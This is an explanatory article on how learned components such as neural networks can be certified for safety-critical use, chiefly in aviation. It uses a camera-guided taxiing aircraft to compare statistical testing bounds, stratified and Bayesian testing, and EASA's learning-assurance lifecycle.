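# Certifying learned components in safety-critical systems

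## What certification requires and why learned components are hard to certify

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. Regulators require it for airliners and many other products whose failure can kill, and they expect evidence that the remaining risk is one society tolerates. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Engineers want such components for jobs that conventional programming does badly, such as interpreting camera images in poor visibility. But approval procedures developed around written software, and engineers cannot produce several kinds of evidence those procedures rely on when the component is a trained network. Aviation's procedures are detailed enough to show where the difficulty lies.

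### From a hazard to an assurance level

An aircraft maker's engineers start by working out how each function of the aircraft could fail and what the failure would do to people on board and nearby, then grade the result by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on large airplanes from the US aviation regulator, sets out five grades and the acceptable failure rate for each, as an average probability per flight hour. The grade also determines the assurance level, from A (strictest) to E, which sets how much evidence the function's software needs. For airborne software, that evidence usually follows DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA. Rapita Systems, a maker of test tools, counts the objectives a developer must meet at each level.

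| Severity | Effect | Accepted rate per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
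| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, no calculation needed | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E | 0 |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the one-in-a-billion figure as a share of the target for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that, or one accident in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years (round numbers, for illustration) accumulates 90 million hours, so a failure at the permitted rate has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once in the life of the fleet.

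For the two strictest targets, the FAA will accept a calculated failure rate up to three times the nominal one. It treats a good calculation as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. A stricter companion rule says that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A designer who uses a neural network where a single failure could be catastrophic therefore presumably needs another safeguard in case the network fails.

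Nobody measures a failure rate for software. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report from an aerospace research consortium whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, describes the assessment of software's contribution to safety as purely qualitative. Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, which breaks at random, but nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so for software they assume that a development process strict enough for the assigned level has removed the errors that matter. The case that software meets the target rate in the table's third column therefore depends on the process requirements in the fourth, and anything that weakens the process also weakens that case.

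Other industries use a similar scheme with different labels. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes safety integrity levels that range from 1, for something like a traffic light, to 4, for electronic flight controls. Unlike aviation's letters, these levels go from least to most critical.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

One example is an aircraft that keeps itself on the runway centreline while taxiing. A camera takes ten pictures a second. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the line, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the nose wheel. A rule-based monitor, a short program that engineers wrote from explicit requirements, checks the aircraft's state during operation. If something is out of limits, the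 monitor switches control from the network to a fallback, a simpler and separately verified behaviour that brakes the aircraft to a stop.

The FAA's safety rule applies during taxi, and harm to ground crew counts towards the severity grade. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst outcome is running off the pavement into a service vehicle, and that the engineers grade this as hazardous. The target is then 10⁻⁷ per hour and the function is Level B. It is less clear whether the network itself must reach Level B. AVSI notes that an item's level depends partly on the surrounding architecture, so a designer might hope that the monitor will allow a lower level for the network.

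### How written software earns approval

The monitor is the easy part of this system to approve. Its developers start with a written requirement, such as "The monitor shall command the brakes if the pilot presses the disconnect button, or if the aircraft is more than 5 metres from the centreline and moving." They then trace the requirement down to the code that implements it, and trace every line of code back up to a requirement. The upward trace is meant to catch code that no requirement calls for, which could do something unintended when a rare condition triggers it.

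Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. According to an older FAA report, its purpose is to check how complete the requirements-based tests are and to support the claim that the software has no unintended function. If all the tests pass but a line of code has never run, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

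The measure gets stricter with the level. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, Level C calls for tests that run every statement, and Level B for tests that also take every decision both ways. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", in which, by the standard's definition as LDRA, another toolmaker, quotes it, each condition must "independently affect that decision's outcome". The monitor's requirement has the form "A or (B and C)", the same form that *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C* uses to explain the idea. Level B would need only two tests of this decision, one in which the brakes come on and one in which they do not. Level A needs four:

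| Test | Button pressed | More than 5 m off | Moving | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Off |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in distance, tests 1 and 3 only in motion, and tests 2 and 4 only in the button, and the outcome changes within each pair. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and over a thousand for a decision with ten conditions, but with this method eleven tests can be enough for ten conditions. By the end, the developers have good grounds for claiming that the code does what the requirements specify and nothing else.

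### Where each step breaks for a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Developers choose the layout and the many labelled examples used for training, but they do not choose the weights, which training adjusts until the outputs come close to the right answers.

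Engineers can write high-level requirements for a learned component, but not the detailed requirements beneath them. They can require a taxiing network to report the distance to the centreline within half a metre, but nobody can specify which patterns of pixels are a centreline. AVSI raises the same problem for recognising pedestrians in road scenes. In practice, the training examples take the place of the specification. The National Academies committee points out that such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the network will behave sensibly between the examples it was trained on. AVSI judged in 2020 that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification.

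Tracing fails in both directions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* notes that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits any direct link between a requirement and its implementation. Losing the upward trace, from implementation to requirement, may matter more because that trace exposes unintended function. The National Academies report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A taxiing network could similarly learn to steer by the runway edge lights or by a shadow that usually falls beside the line. Test pictures from the same airports would contain the same lights and shadows, so the network would still score well.

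Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless, because a network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure. The code that runs a network is a few loops that multiply, add and apply the fixed function, and every picture passes through all of it. Many networks also make a decision at each unit, keeping the sum if it is positive and replacing it with zero otherwise. But any ordinary picture produces positive sums at some units and negative sums at others, so a single picture takes that decision both ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

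The existing standards are still useful. The loops must be correct, and so must the transfer from the powerful machines used for training to the small computer on the aircraft, because moving between them can introduce slight numerical differences. AVSI concludes that current guidance is necessary but not sufficient for learned components.

Standards bodies came to a similar view. On 30 April 2021 the US-based SAE International issued a "statement of concerns" written jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The document, published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), compares the aviation standards for systems, software and hardware with the way developers build learned components. Warwick reports, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, that it concludes the existing standards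 are inadequate and the industry needs new means of compliance. Besides the problems with requirements and tracing, Bezzecchi and colleagues list among its concerns gaps in training data, behaviour that neither designers nor users can explain, and the difficulty of fitting a probabilistic component into deterministic systems.

The National Academies committee illustrates the shortfall by contrasting 97.0 per cent correct answers on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly expected of a safety-critical system. The ImageNet figure, from a 2019 paper, is measured per image, while the aviation target counts dangerous failures per hour, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. The taxiing camera produces 36,000 pictures an hour. A single bad reading barely moves the aircraft, but a run of bad readings in the same direction could take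 it off the pavement.

The committee's better argument does not depend on the accuracy figure. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and the easiest way to lower an average is often to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers look at the worst case.

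### Frozen models and the operating domain

Certification depends heavily on whether the network can change after approval. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines a static model as one whose weights and structure stay fixed once training ends. Evidence that engineers gather about a static model continues to apply, but a model that keeps learning in service becomes a different component with each update. AVSI warns that the manufacturer then loses track of which version is flying, crews cannot count on consistent behaviour, and the model may learn the wrong lesson. It recommends that manufacturers collect data in service, retrain on the ground and recertify before they install the new version. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems, and its first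 approvals will cover only learned systems.

A frozen model does not learn from new situations. The National Academies committee argues that a system operating in an open world will keep encountering things absent from its training data, and so needs an "outer loop" that detects novelties, collects new examples and retrains the model. Each retraining produces a new frozen model, and some of the evidence gathered for the old one no longer applies.

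Evidence about a frozen model also holds only within its operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the taxiing aircraft, these might be daylight, a painted centreline, a dry or wet surface and no snow. Enforcing these conditions is harder than stating them. A system that uses its own camera to detect fog relies on perception that fog degrades, and the committee warns that a domain detector built from learned parts will also make errors.

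### What an approver wants to know

For the taxiing aircraft, as for any system with a learned part, an approver needs answers to four questions.

- How often does it fail? The answer is a failure rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, or per demand for a function that the system calls on only occasionally.
- Does it degrade safely? If dirt covers half the lens, the system should lose capability in planned steps, each of them safe. Braking to a stop looks like a safe last step until another aircraft is about to land on the same runway.
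- Can effects that nobody listed upset it? Designers can test against glare and rain because they thought of them. A seam of fresh tar that happens to look like a painted line may be on nobody's list.
- Can anyone predict its behaviour? A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same picture, but an approver wants to know in advance roughly what it will do with a picture that nobody has tried.

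The sources differ on how predictable trained models are. Bezzecchi and colleagues hold that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, while AVSI cites experiments in which changes too slight for a person to notice led to wrong outputs. Both can be right if "similar" means similar by the statistics of the training data, which may not match what a person would call similar. That consistency would then be of little help to an approver, who can judge similarity only by eye.

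There are five competing views on what should justify approving a learned component. Some would rely on statistical testing, running the frozen component on enough representative cases to put an upper limit on its failure rate. Others rely on learning assurance, a controlled development process with planned activities to find and correct errors in the data and training. A third group wants mathematical proof that no input within a stated range can lead to an unsafe output. Designers who use runtime assurance accept that they cannot fully verify the network, so they limit what it can do with a rule-based monitor and a fallback. The most cautious group argues that learned components should be kept out of the most critical functions because no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates those functions require.

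## Approval by statistical testing

In statistical testing, testers run the component on many representative cases and count its dangerous failures. The authority approves the component if the resulting upper limit on its failure rate is no higher than the target. Approval doesn't require anyone to explain how the network arrives at its outputs.

### The case for a black box

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) argue for treating a neural network as a black box, judged only by its inputs and outputs. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. The three point out that network designs are too numerous and change too fast for an authority to certify each one, and that allowing only designs people can interpret would give up much of the performance that makes networks worth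 using. Engineers already qualify hardware by testing how it performs. Under the scheme Durand and colleagues propose, an approver mainly needs the trained model and test data that its developers have never seen.

The way neural networks are trained supports approval by statistical testing. Training only lowers the average error over a sample, so any claim a developer bases on it is statistical: how large the errors are and how often they occur on a given kind of data. Stating that claim as a failure rate with a confidence limit lets someone else check it, which tracing the network's code does not.

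A frozen network normally returns the same output for the same picture, so its failure probability comes from chance in which picture it receives next. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply this reasoning to software in general, where a given input either always causes a failure or never does. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, compares inputs to balls in an urn, with more balls for more common inputs. Testing means drawing balls to estimate the share that cause failures.

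The urn model applies only if the output depends on the current input and not on data stored from earlier inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system as evidence of its reliability. Each run from start-up to shut-down is a single long input that will probably never recur, so the record is very weak evidence. A network that processes one picture at a time and stores nothing between pictures fits the urn model better than much conventional software does.

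A measured rate also helps engineers decide what to improve. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B fail together. C's failure rate is 10⁻⁵ and B's is 10⁻². Analysts often enter a tiny figure such as 10⁻³¹ for software, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for A, and A and B fail independently, they fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁴. That is ten times C's rate, so engineers should focus on improving A and B.

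Ladkin and Littlewood add that IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets reliability targets for safety functions but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its part of those targets. They knew of very few adequate demonstrations and thought such demonstrations should be routine.

### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so testers look for the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

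(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the probability of n trials without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the failure probability were above 3/n, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. The same rule applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

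To show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the aviation target for "major" failures, testers therefore need about 300,000 failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence, or 460,000 at 99 per cent. This might be feasible for the taxiing aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft each taxi for 200 hours a year (illustrative figures), and the network runs in "shadow mode", computing its estimates while pilots steer, the fleet collects 300,000 hours in 18 months. But the taxi function in the example had a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which needs 30 million hours, or 150 years for the same fleet.

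A single failure changes the figures considerably. The calculation must now include the ways of getting exactly one failure as well as none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74/n

After 300,000 hours with one failure, the upper limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the component misses its target. A test that allows for one failure needs about 474,000 hours.

It's worth deciding in advance how many failures to allow. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying models that may decline to answer, gives the general rule that the upper limit on the failure rate meets the target exactly when a component failing at the target rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing as well as the tested component or better. Developers can use the same calculation to predict whether a good component will pass. One with a true rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times better than required, still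 has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 hours. If the test instead runs for 474,000 hours with one failure allowed, the component's chance of not passing drops to about 8 per cent.

The test plan must also stay fixed. Ray and Thakkar (2026) warn in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that classical limits hold only if the number of trials is chosen before anyone looks at the results. Suppose a developer restarts the test after every failure and submits the first clean run of 300,000 hours. A component that fails at exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and so a 64 per cent chance of passing within twenty attempts. Retraining after each failure does not remove the problem, because a bad network can still pass by luck on any of the twenty attempts. Ray and Thakkar use "anytime-valid" limits, which are somewhat wider but hold whenever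 the tester stops.

### Exact limits and Hoeffding's inequality

The 3/n rule is the zero-failure case of the exact binomial limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies learned by trial and error, relies on this limit because the limit's guarantee holds for any number of trials and any true failure rate. Common approximations give false assurance at the very low failure rates that matter here.

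Some certification proposals use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It applies to the average of n independent values in a known range. If that range is 0 to 1, the chance that the observed average falls short of the true one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For a clean test at 99 per cent confidence, this gives n = 4.6/(2t²), while the exact limit gives only 4.6/t. The inequality requires more tests than necessary here because it must hold for the most variable case, such as a fair coin, and the results of a component that almost never fails vary very little.

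| Upper limit to show | Failure-free trials, exact limit | Failure-free trials, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 460 | 23,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 23 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

For the same component, at a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and 99 per cent confidence, the choice of formula multiplies the required testing by 50,000.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that, before any testing, an authority publicly set the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must tolerate. The developer then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure probability, and the system passes only if that limit is no higher than the acceptable probability. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing the weights. The paper's example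 is automatic emergency braking, with an acceptable failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence.

Since the upper limit is the measured rate plus a margin for error, the margin must be no more than 10⁻⁹ even if the test finds no failures. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it. If scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the required sample size is the last figure in the table. A computer that tested a million pictures a second would take over 70,000 years to test that many. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that using it could mean rejecting systems that are safe enough.

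The tool they build on, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), has a far larger margin of error. It takes a sample of pictures that the network classifies correctly, disturbs each one slightly at random many times, and estimates how often the disturbance upsets the network's output. It then averages the scores over the sample and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average. Its test on a standard set of small images used 100 pictures per category and accepted an error of up to 5 percentage points. The best category, airplanes, scored 99.91 per cent. With that margin, the result is compatible with a failure probability of about 5 per cent, 50 million times the limit in the braking example.

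Even the 5-point margin depends on assuming that the scores fall within a narrow range. For 100 scores that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the chance of the average overstating the truth by more than 5 points is at most 61 per cent. Levy and colleagues get a bound below 0.0005 per cent for airplanes because they assume the scores lie within five standard deviations of the mean, which they justify with a normal distribution. A safety assessor is looking for pictures on which the network is unusually fragile, and the scores for those pictures could lie well outside that range.

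The tool's measurements also fall short of what the certificate would state in other ways. The acceptable probability is per hour of operation, but the tool estimates a probability per disturbed picture. The tool also discards pictures that the network gets wrong before they are disturbed, so it would not count a pedestrian the network misses in the original picture. The braking example describes the steps but reports no measurements. These problems don't invalidate Levy and Perl's idea of fixing a public threshold before an independent test. With the exact limit and a count of actual failures, such a test would need 4.6 billion independent trials for 10⁻⁹, which is still far too many, but it looks practical for 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

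### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures depend on three assumptions: the test inputs follow the operational profile, the trials are independent, and a person or an automated check can reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones.

The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that test inputs must have exactly the same distribution as inputs in service, because a near match can hide a failure. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The supplier's records do not contain that combination. If it occurs occasionally in the new application, the software will fail occasionally, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise the same. Unrecorded influences can cause similar problems. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program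 did not depend on GPS at all, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Ashmore is less strict, and thinks an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for many design decisions. He suggests testing under several plausible profiles if the true one is uncertain. An estimate within a factor of ten seems adequate for deciding which part of a system to improve, but it is harder to accept for approval, since an error that large can put the component on the wrong side of the limit.

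Shadow mode has a subtler version of this problem. While a pilot steers, the taxiing aircraft stays close to the centreline, so the camera rarely sees the line from far off to one side. Once the network steers, its errors carry the aircraft to places the pilot would have avoided, and the pictures from there may be the ones it handles worst. A clean record in shadow mode therefore covers somewhat different inputs from those the network will meet when it steers. A change in the profile after approval would weaken the limit in the same way.

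The taxiing network processes ten pictures a second, or 300,000 in just over eight hours, but these are not 300,000 independent trials. Successive pictures are almost the same, and if a shadow misleads the network in one, it will probably do so in the next fifty. *CORE-RL* requires independence between whole episodes for this reason. Ladkin and Littlewood likewise treat everything a program receives between one reset and the next as one input. For the aircraft, the natural trial is one complete taxi run, from when the network takes control to when it hands control back. Even then, twenty runs at one airport on one sunny afternoon share the same light and the same paint, so they count as fewer than twenty independent trials.

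Durand and colleagues divided their data for a network that finds runways during landing so that no two images from the same landing sequence were split between the training set and the certification set. The certification set held 3,488 real images from nine flights. If the network made no mistakes on them, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure probability would be just under one in a thousand if the images were independent, and 28 per cent if each flight counted as one trial. The correct limit is somewhere in between, and both figures are well above their target for the detector of one failure in 10,000 approaches.

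Testers call the means of deciding whether an output is correct an oracle. For the taxiing aircraft, it could be a precise positioning system that records the true distance from the centreline. An oracle that misses failures weakens the result in proportion. If it catches only half of them, a test that finds no failures gives an upper limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. The oracle can also be the slowest part of testing. Ashmore reports an automated test set-up for a control program that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core with the oracle, and about a million a second without it. The gap is presumably much wider when people have to label images to provide the right answers, as with Durand and colleagues' runways.

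A simulator solves the oracle problem because it sets the simulated aircraft's position, and it can produce any number of separate runs. But it weakens the first assumption, because rendered images differ from real ones in ways that may affect a network's performance. Durand and colleagues therefore ask for flight tests to validate any simulator, and they kept synthetic images out of their certification set.

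### Testing by situation

A single failure rate can hide large differences between conditions. In stratified testing, engineers divide the operating domain into situations, test the component in each, and weight each result by how often the situation occurs. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of service and the component fails in it with probability pᵢ, the overall failure probability is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all situations.

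Suppose that 90 per cent of taxi runs take place on dry pavement, 9 per cent on wet pavement and 1 per cent with a low sun ahead, and that testers can carry out 30,000 runs. The table gives 95 per cent upper limits on the failure rate, in failures per 10,000 runs, if no run fails.

| Situation | Runs in proportion to use | Limit | Equal runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 27,000 | 1.1 | 10,000 | 3 |
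| Wet | 2,700 | 11 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Low sun | 300 | 100 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Overall | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 2.7 |

The overall limits assume the worst distribution of hidden failures among the situations. Testing in proportion to use gives the best overall limit but cannot rule out failure in one low-sun run in a hundred. Equal testing improves the low-sun limit more than thirtyfold but makes the overall limit nearly three times worse. An authority that cares only about the overall limit should prefer proportional testing, but one that also wants to decide whether to permit taxiing into a low sun needs something closer to equal testing.

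In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp turn this idea into a method for estimating performance from data that a component collects in service or in shadow mode. For each situation, the method keeps a count of successes and failures and an explicit measure of uncertainty that shrinks as cases accumulate. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides the evidence between the possibilities. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, the estimates settled close to the true rates and stayed more uncertain for rare situations.

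They then tested a standard object detector on driving images to estimate the proportion of people it detects. The estimate was 65 per cent over all 24,650 people, 65 per cent in clear daylight and 58 per cent on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it was 25 per cent, based on just 22 cases, of which the detector found five. This low rate has almost no effect on the pooled estimate, because those 22 cases are less than 0.1 per cent of the data.

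If the 22 cases were independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of 22 would run from about 8 to 45 per cent, so the detector would almost certainly be worse in fog. But Herd and colleagues count each person as a trial, and people in the same foggy picture are not independent, so the real interval is wider. They suggest either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data there first, and both seem sensible.

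The method's estimates need some care when used for approval. It starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which have little effect on an estimate based on thousands of cases but a large effect when there is only one. The data contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates a 33 per cent chance of success there and marks the estimate as highly uncertain. An exact upper limit on the failure probability would be 100 per cent, since one miss in one trial is compatible with a detector that never detects trucks in fog at night.

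Herd and colleagues themselves discuss other limits. Failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and the total leaves out situations that nobody listed. Dividing situations more finely would help with clustering, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, most with little or no data.

### Getting more from each test

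Several groups have tried to reduce the number of trials by adding other information. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Durand and colleagues later built into a full certification argument for Xwing's runway detector. A few parameters describe each landing picture, such as the angle of descent and the distance to the runway in the worked example. A flight simulator draws the picture, and the detector either finds the runway or misses it.

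The method chooses its tests instead of drawing them at random. It uses a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail. Each round tests one point where the surrogate's prediction is least certain, one on the predicted edge of the failure region, and one inside that region where real approaches are likely. The method then updates the surrogate with the results. After the last round, it applies the surrogate to a fine grid of conditions and adds up the operational likelihood of those where the surrogate predicts failure.

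Durand and colleagues stopped after 33 rounds, or about 100 simulated pictures, to show what happens when a component misses its target. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, against the target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They suggest that an applicant could respond by using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it met the target, or by telling the developers in general terms where it fails. They would not give the developers the failed pictures, since a network trained on those would pass the next test without improving on other pictures. They reported at the time that the work was supplementing the FAA's certification process for the cargo aircraft.

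A hundred random trials without a failure would only support an upper limit of 3 per cent on the probability of failure, so most of the precision comes from the surrogate. The surrogate is reliable only if nearby conditions give similar results and the chosen parameters capture what makes the detector fail. The result is an estimate, with no confidence limit to account for errors in the surrogate. It also depends on an assumed profile. Moss and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees for the angle of descent, and Durand and colleagues used 0.3. Both values could have been measured from flight records, as Moss and colleagues point out.

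In September 2026, Ray and Thakkar combined sampling with proof in a tool called DiSE, which divides a program's inputs into regions according to the program's branches. It then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to try to prove that all inputs in a region behave alike. If the proof succeeds, the region needs no more testing; otherwise, DiSE samples inputs from it. The final margin of error is the sampling error plus the probability that an input falls in a region that remains unexamined.

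In one example, a program always behaves safely for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43 per cent of use, and a solver proves this in one step. All further tests use inputs from the remaining 0.57 per cent, so each provides as much evidence as about 176 tests drawn from all inputs. This approach could greatly reduce the number of tests needed for strict targets. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ at 95 per cent confidence takes three billion failure-free runs with sampling alone. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of use, three million runs are enough, and if it covers all but a millionth, three thousand are enough.

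Those last figures were calculated, and the experimental results were more mixed. On 126 benchmark programs, DiSE gave exact answers for 59, against 51 for a purely symbolic method and none for plain sampling. But plain sampling gave a narrower range on 62 of the programs and had the smaller typical error. DiSE did best where failures were rare and confined to a region that the solver could isolate. On one such program it reached a decision after about 520 runs, while plain sampling had not reached one after 200,000.

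All of these were ordinary programs working on whole numbers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a comparable method for networks. Its algorithm divides the inputs into regions that are provably safe, provably unsafe or undecided, and keeps splitting the undecided ones until their total probability is as small as the user wants. The true probability of safe behaviour then lies within a guaranteed range. But both methods require the probability of each region of inputs. DiSE assumes that the inputs vary independently and that their distributions are known exactly. Neither assumption holds for camera images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and nobody can specify how likely each possible picture of a runway is.

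## Approval by a controlled development process

Even a test score of 99.9 per cent means little unless the approver knows where the test pictures came from, who labelled them, and how many earlier versions of the network the developers had already tried on them. Supporters of learning assurance therefore conclude that confidence should come mainly from controlling how developers make the component, with an authority auditing the records along the way.

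Authorities already rely on a controlled development process when they approve hand-written software, but that process starts from detailed requirements, which a neural network lacks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Learning assurance therefore applies most of its controls to the data.

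### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. In 2019 and 2020 the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based aids for pilots, to add a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists the steps of the W, and EASA turned them into numbered objectives in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024.

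The process starts with requirements for the learned component, including its operating domain. EASA distinguishes the whole system's domain from the network's. For the taxiing aircraft, the system's domain might use terms familiar to an operator, such as daylight and a minimum visibility. The network's domain adds quantities that affect the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its limits can be narrower than the system's if the network performs well enough in only part of the range, and the developers must then plan how to detect that the aircraft has left those limits. They also write requirements for the data's accuracy, origin and labelling method, and for how separate the training and test data must be.

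In the next stage, data management, the developers collect pictures, label them with the right answers, clean them, and show that they are complete and representative. The data are complete if they cover the whole domain. Developers can check this by dividing the range of each parameter into steps and counting the pictures in each combination. With ten parameters and five steps each, there are almost ten million combinations, and most would contain no pictures.

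EASA asks that tests of the trained network's performance cover all pairs of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations, so the test pictures must cover 1,125 combinations. This is manageable because each picture counts towards 45 of them. But a test set can cover every pair and still contain no picture that combines a low sun, a wet surface and worn paint.

Representativeness means that the data follow the distribution expected in service. For a simple quantity such as time of day, developers can compare the two distributions with standard statistical tests. Images are harder to compare, and EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background. One suggestion is to use a separate program to estimate whether a set of pictures comes from the intended domain. MLEAP, a research project that EASA set up to find practical methods for such checks, concluded that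 assessing completeness requires several methods and a lot of expert judgement in each case. As in stratified testing, completeness and representativeness conflict, because extra low-sun pictures improve the coverage but distort the proportions.

The developers then divide the data into three sets. They train the network on the first, compare candidate networks on the second (the validation set), and hold back the third (the test set) until they have chosen one. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in either of the other sets. Taken literally, this condition is weak for video, because successive frames count as different data points even when they are nearly identical. Assigning whole runs or whole airports to a single set gives a much better test.

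Before training, the developers write down the network's layout, the error measure that training will minimise, and the performance the network must reach. EASA wants a type of model flexible enough to fit the data, but not so flexible that its errors depend on which examples it was trained on. EASA also asks how stable the training is. If the developers remove some examples, add a few wrong labels or start from different random weights, they should get a network that behaves in much the same way. If they don't, the chosen network's good score may be partly due to luck.

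Verification uses the test set. EASA asks developers to measure overall performance, run tests based on each requirement, and check that the network is stable under small disturbances such as sensor noise and robust in harder conditions. The robustness tests include fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and "adversarial" inputs chosen to mislead the network. If the network falls short and the developers correct the data or retrain, the old test set may no longer be valid, because they now know what is in it, and they may have to collect a new one. This makes it harder to pass by luck after many attempts, but a failed verification can require another season of taxi runs.

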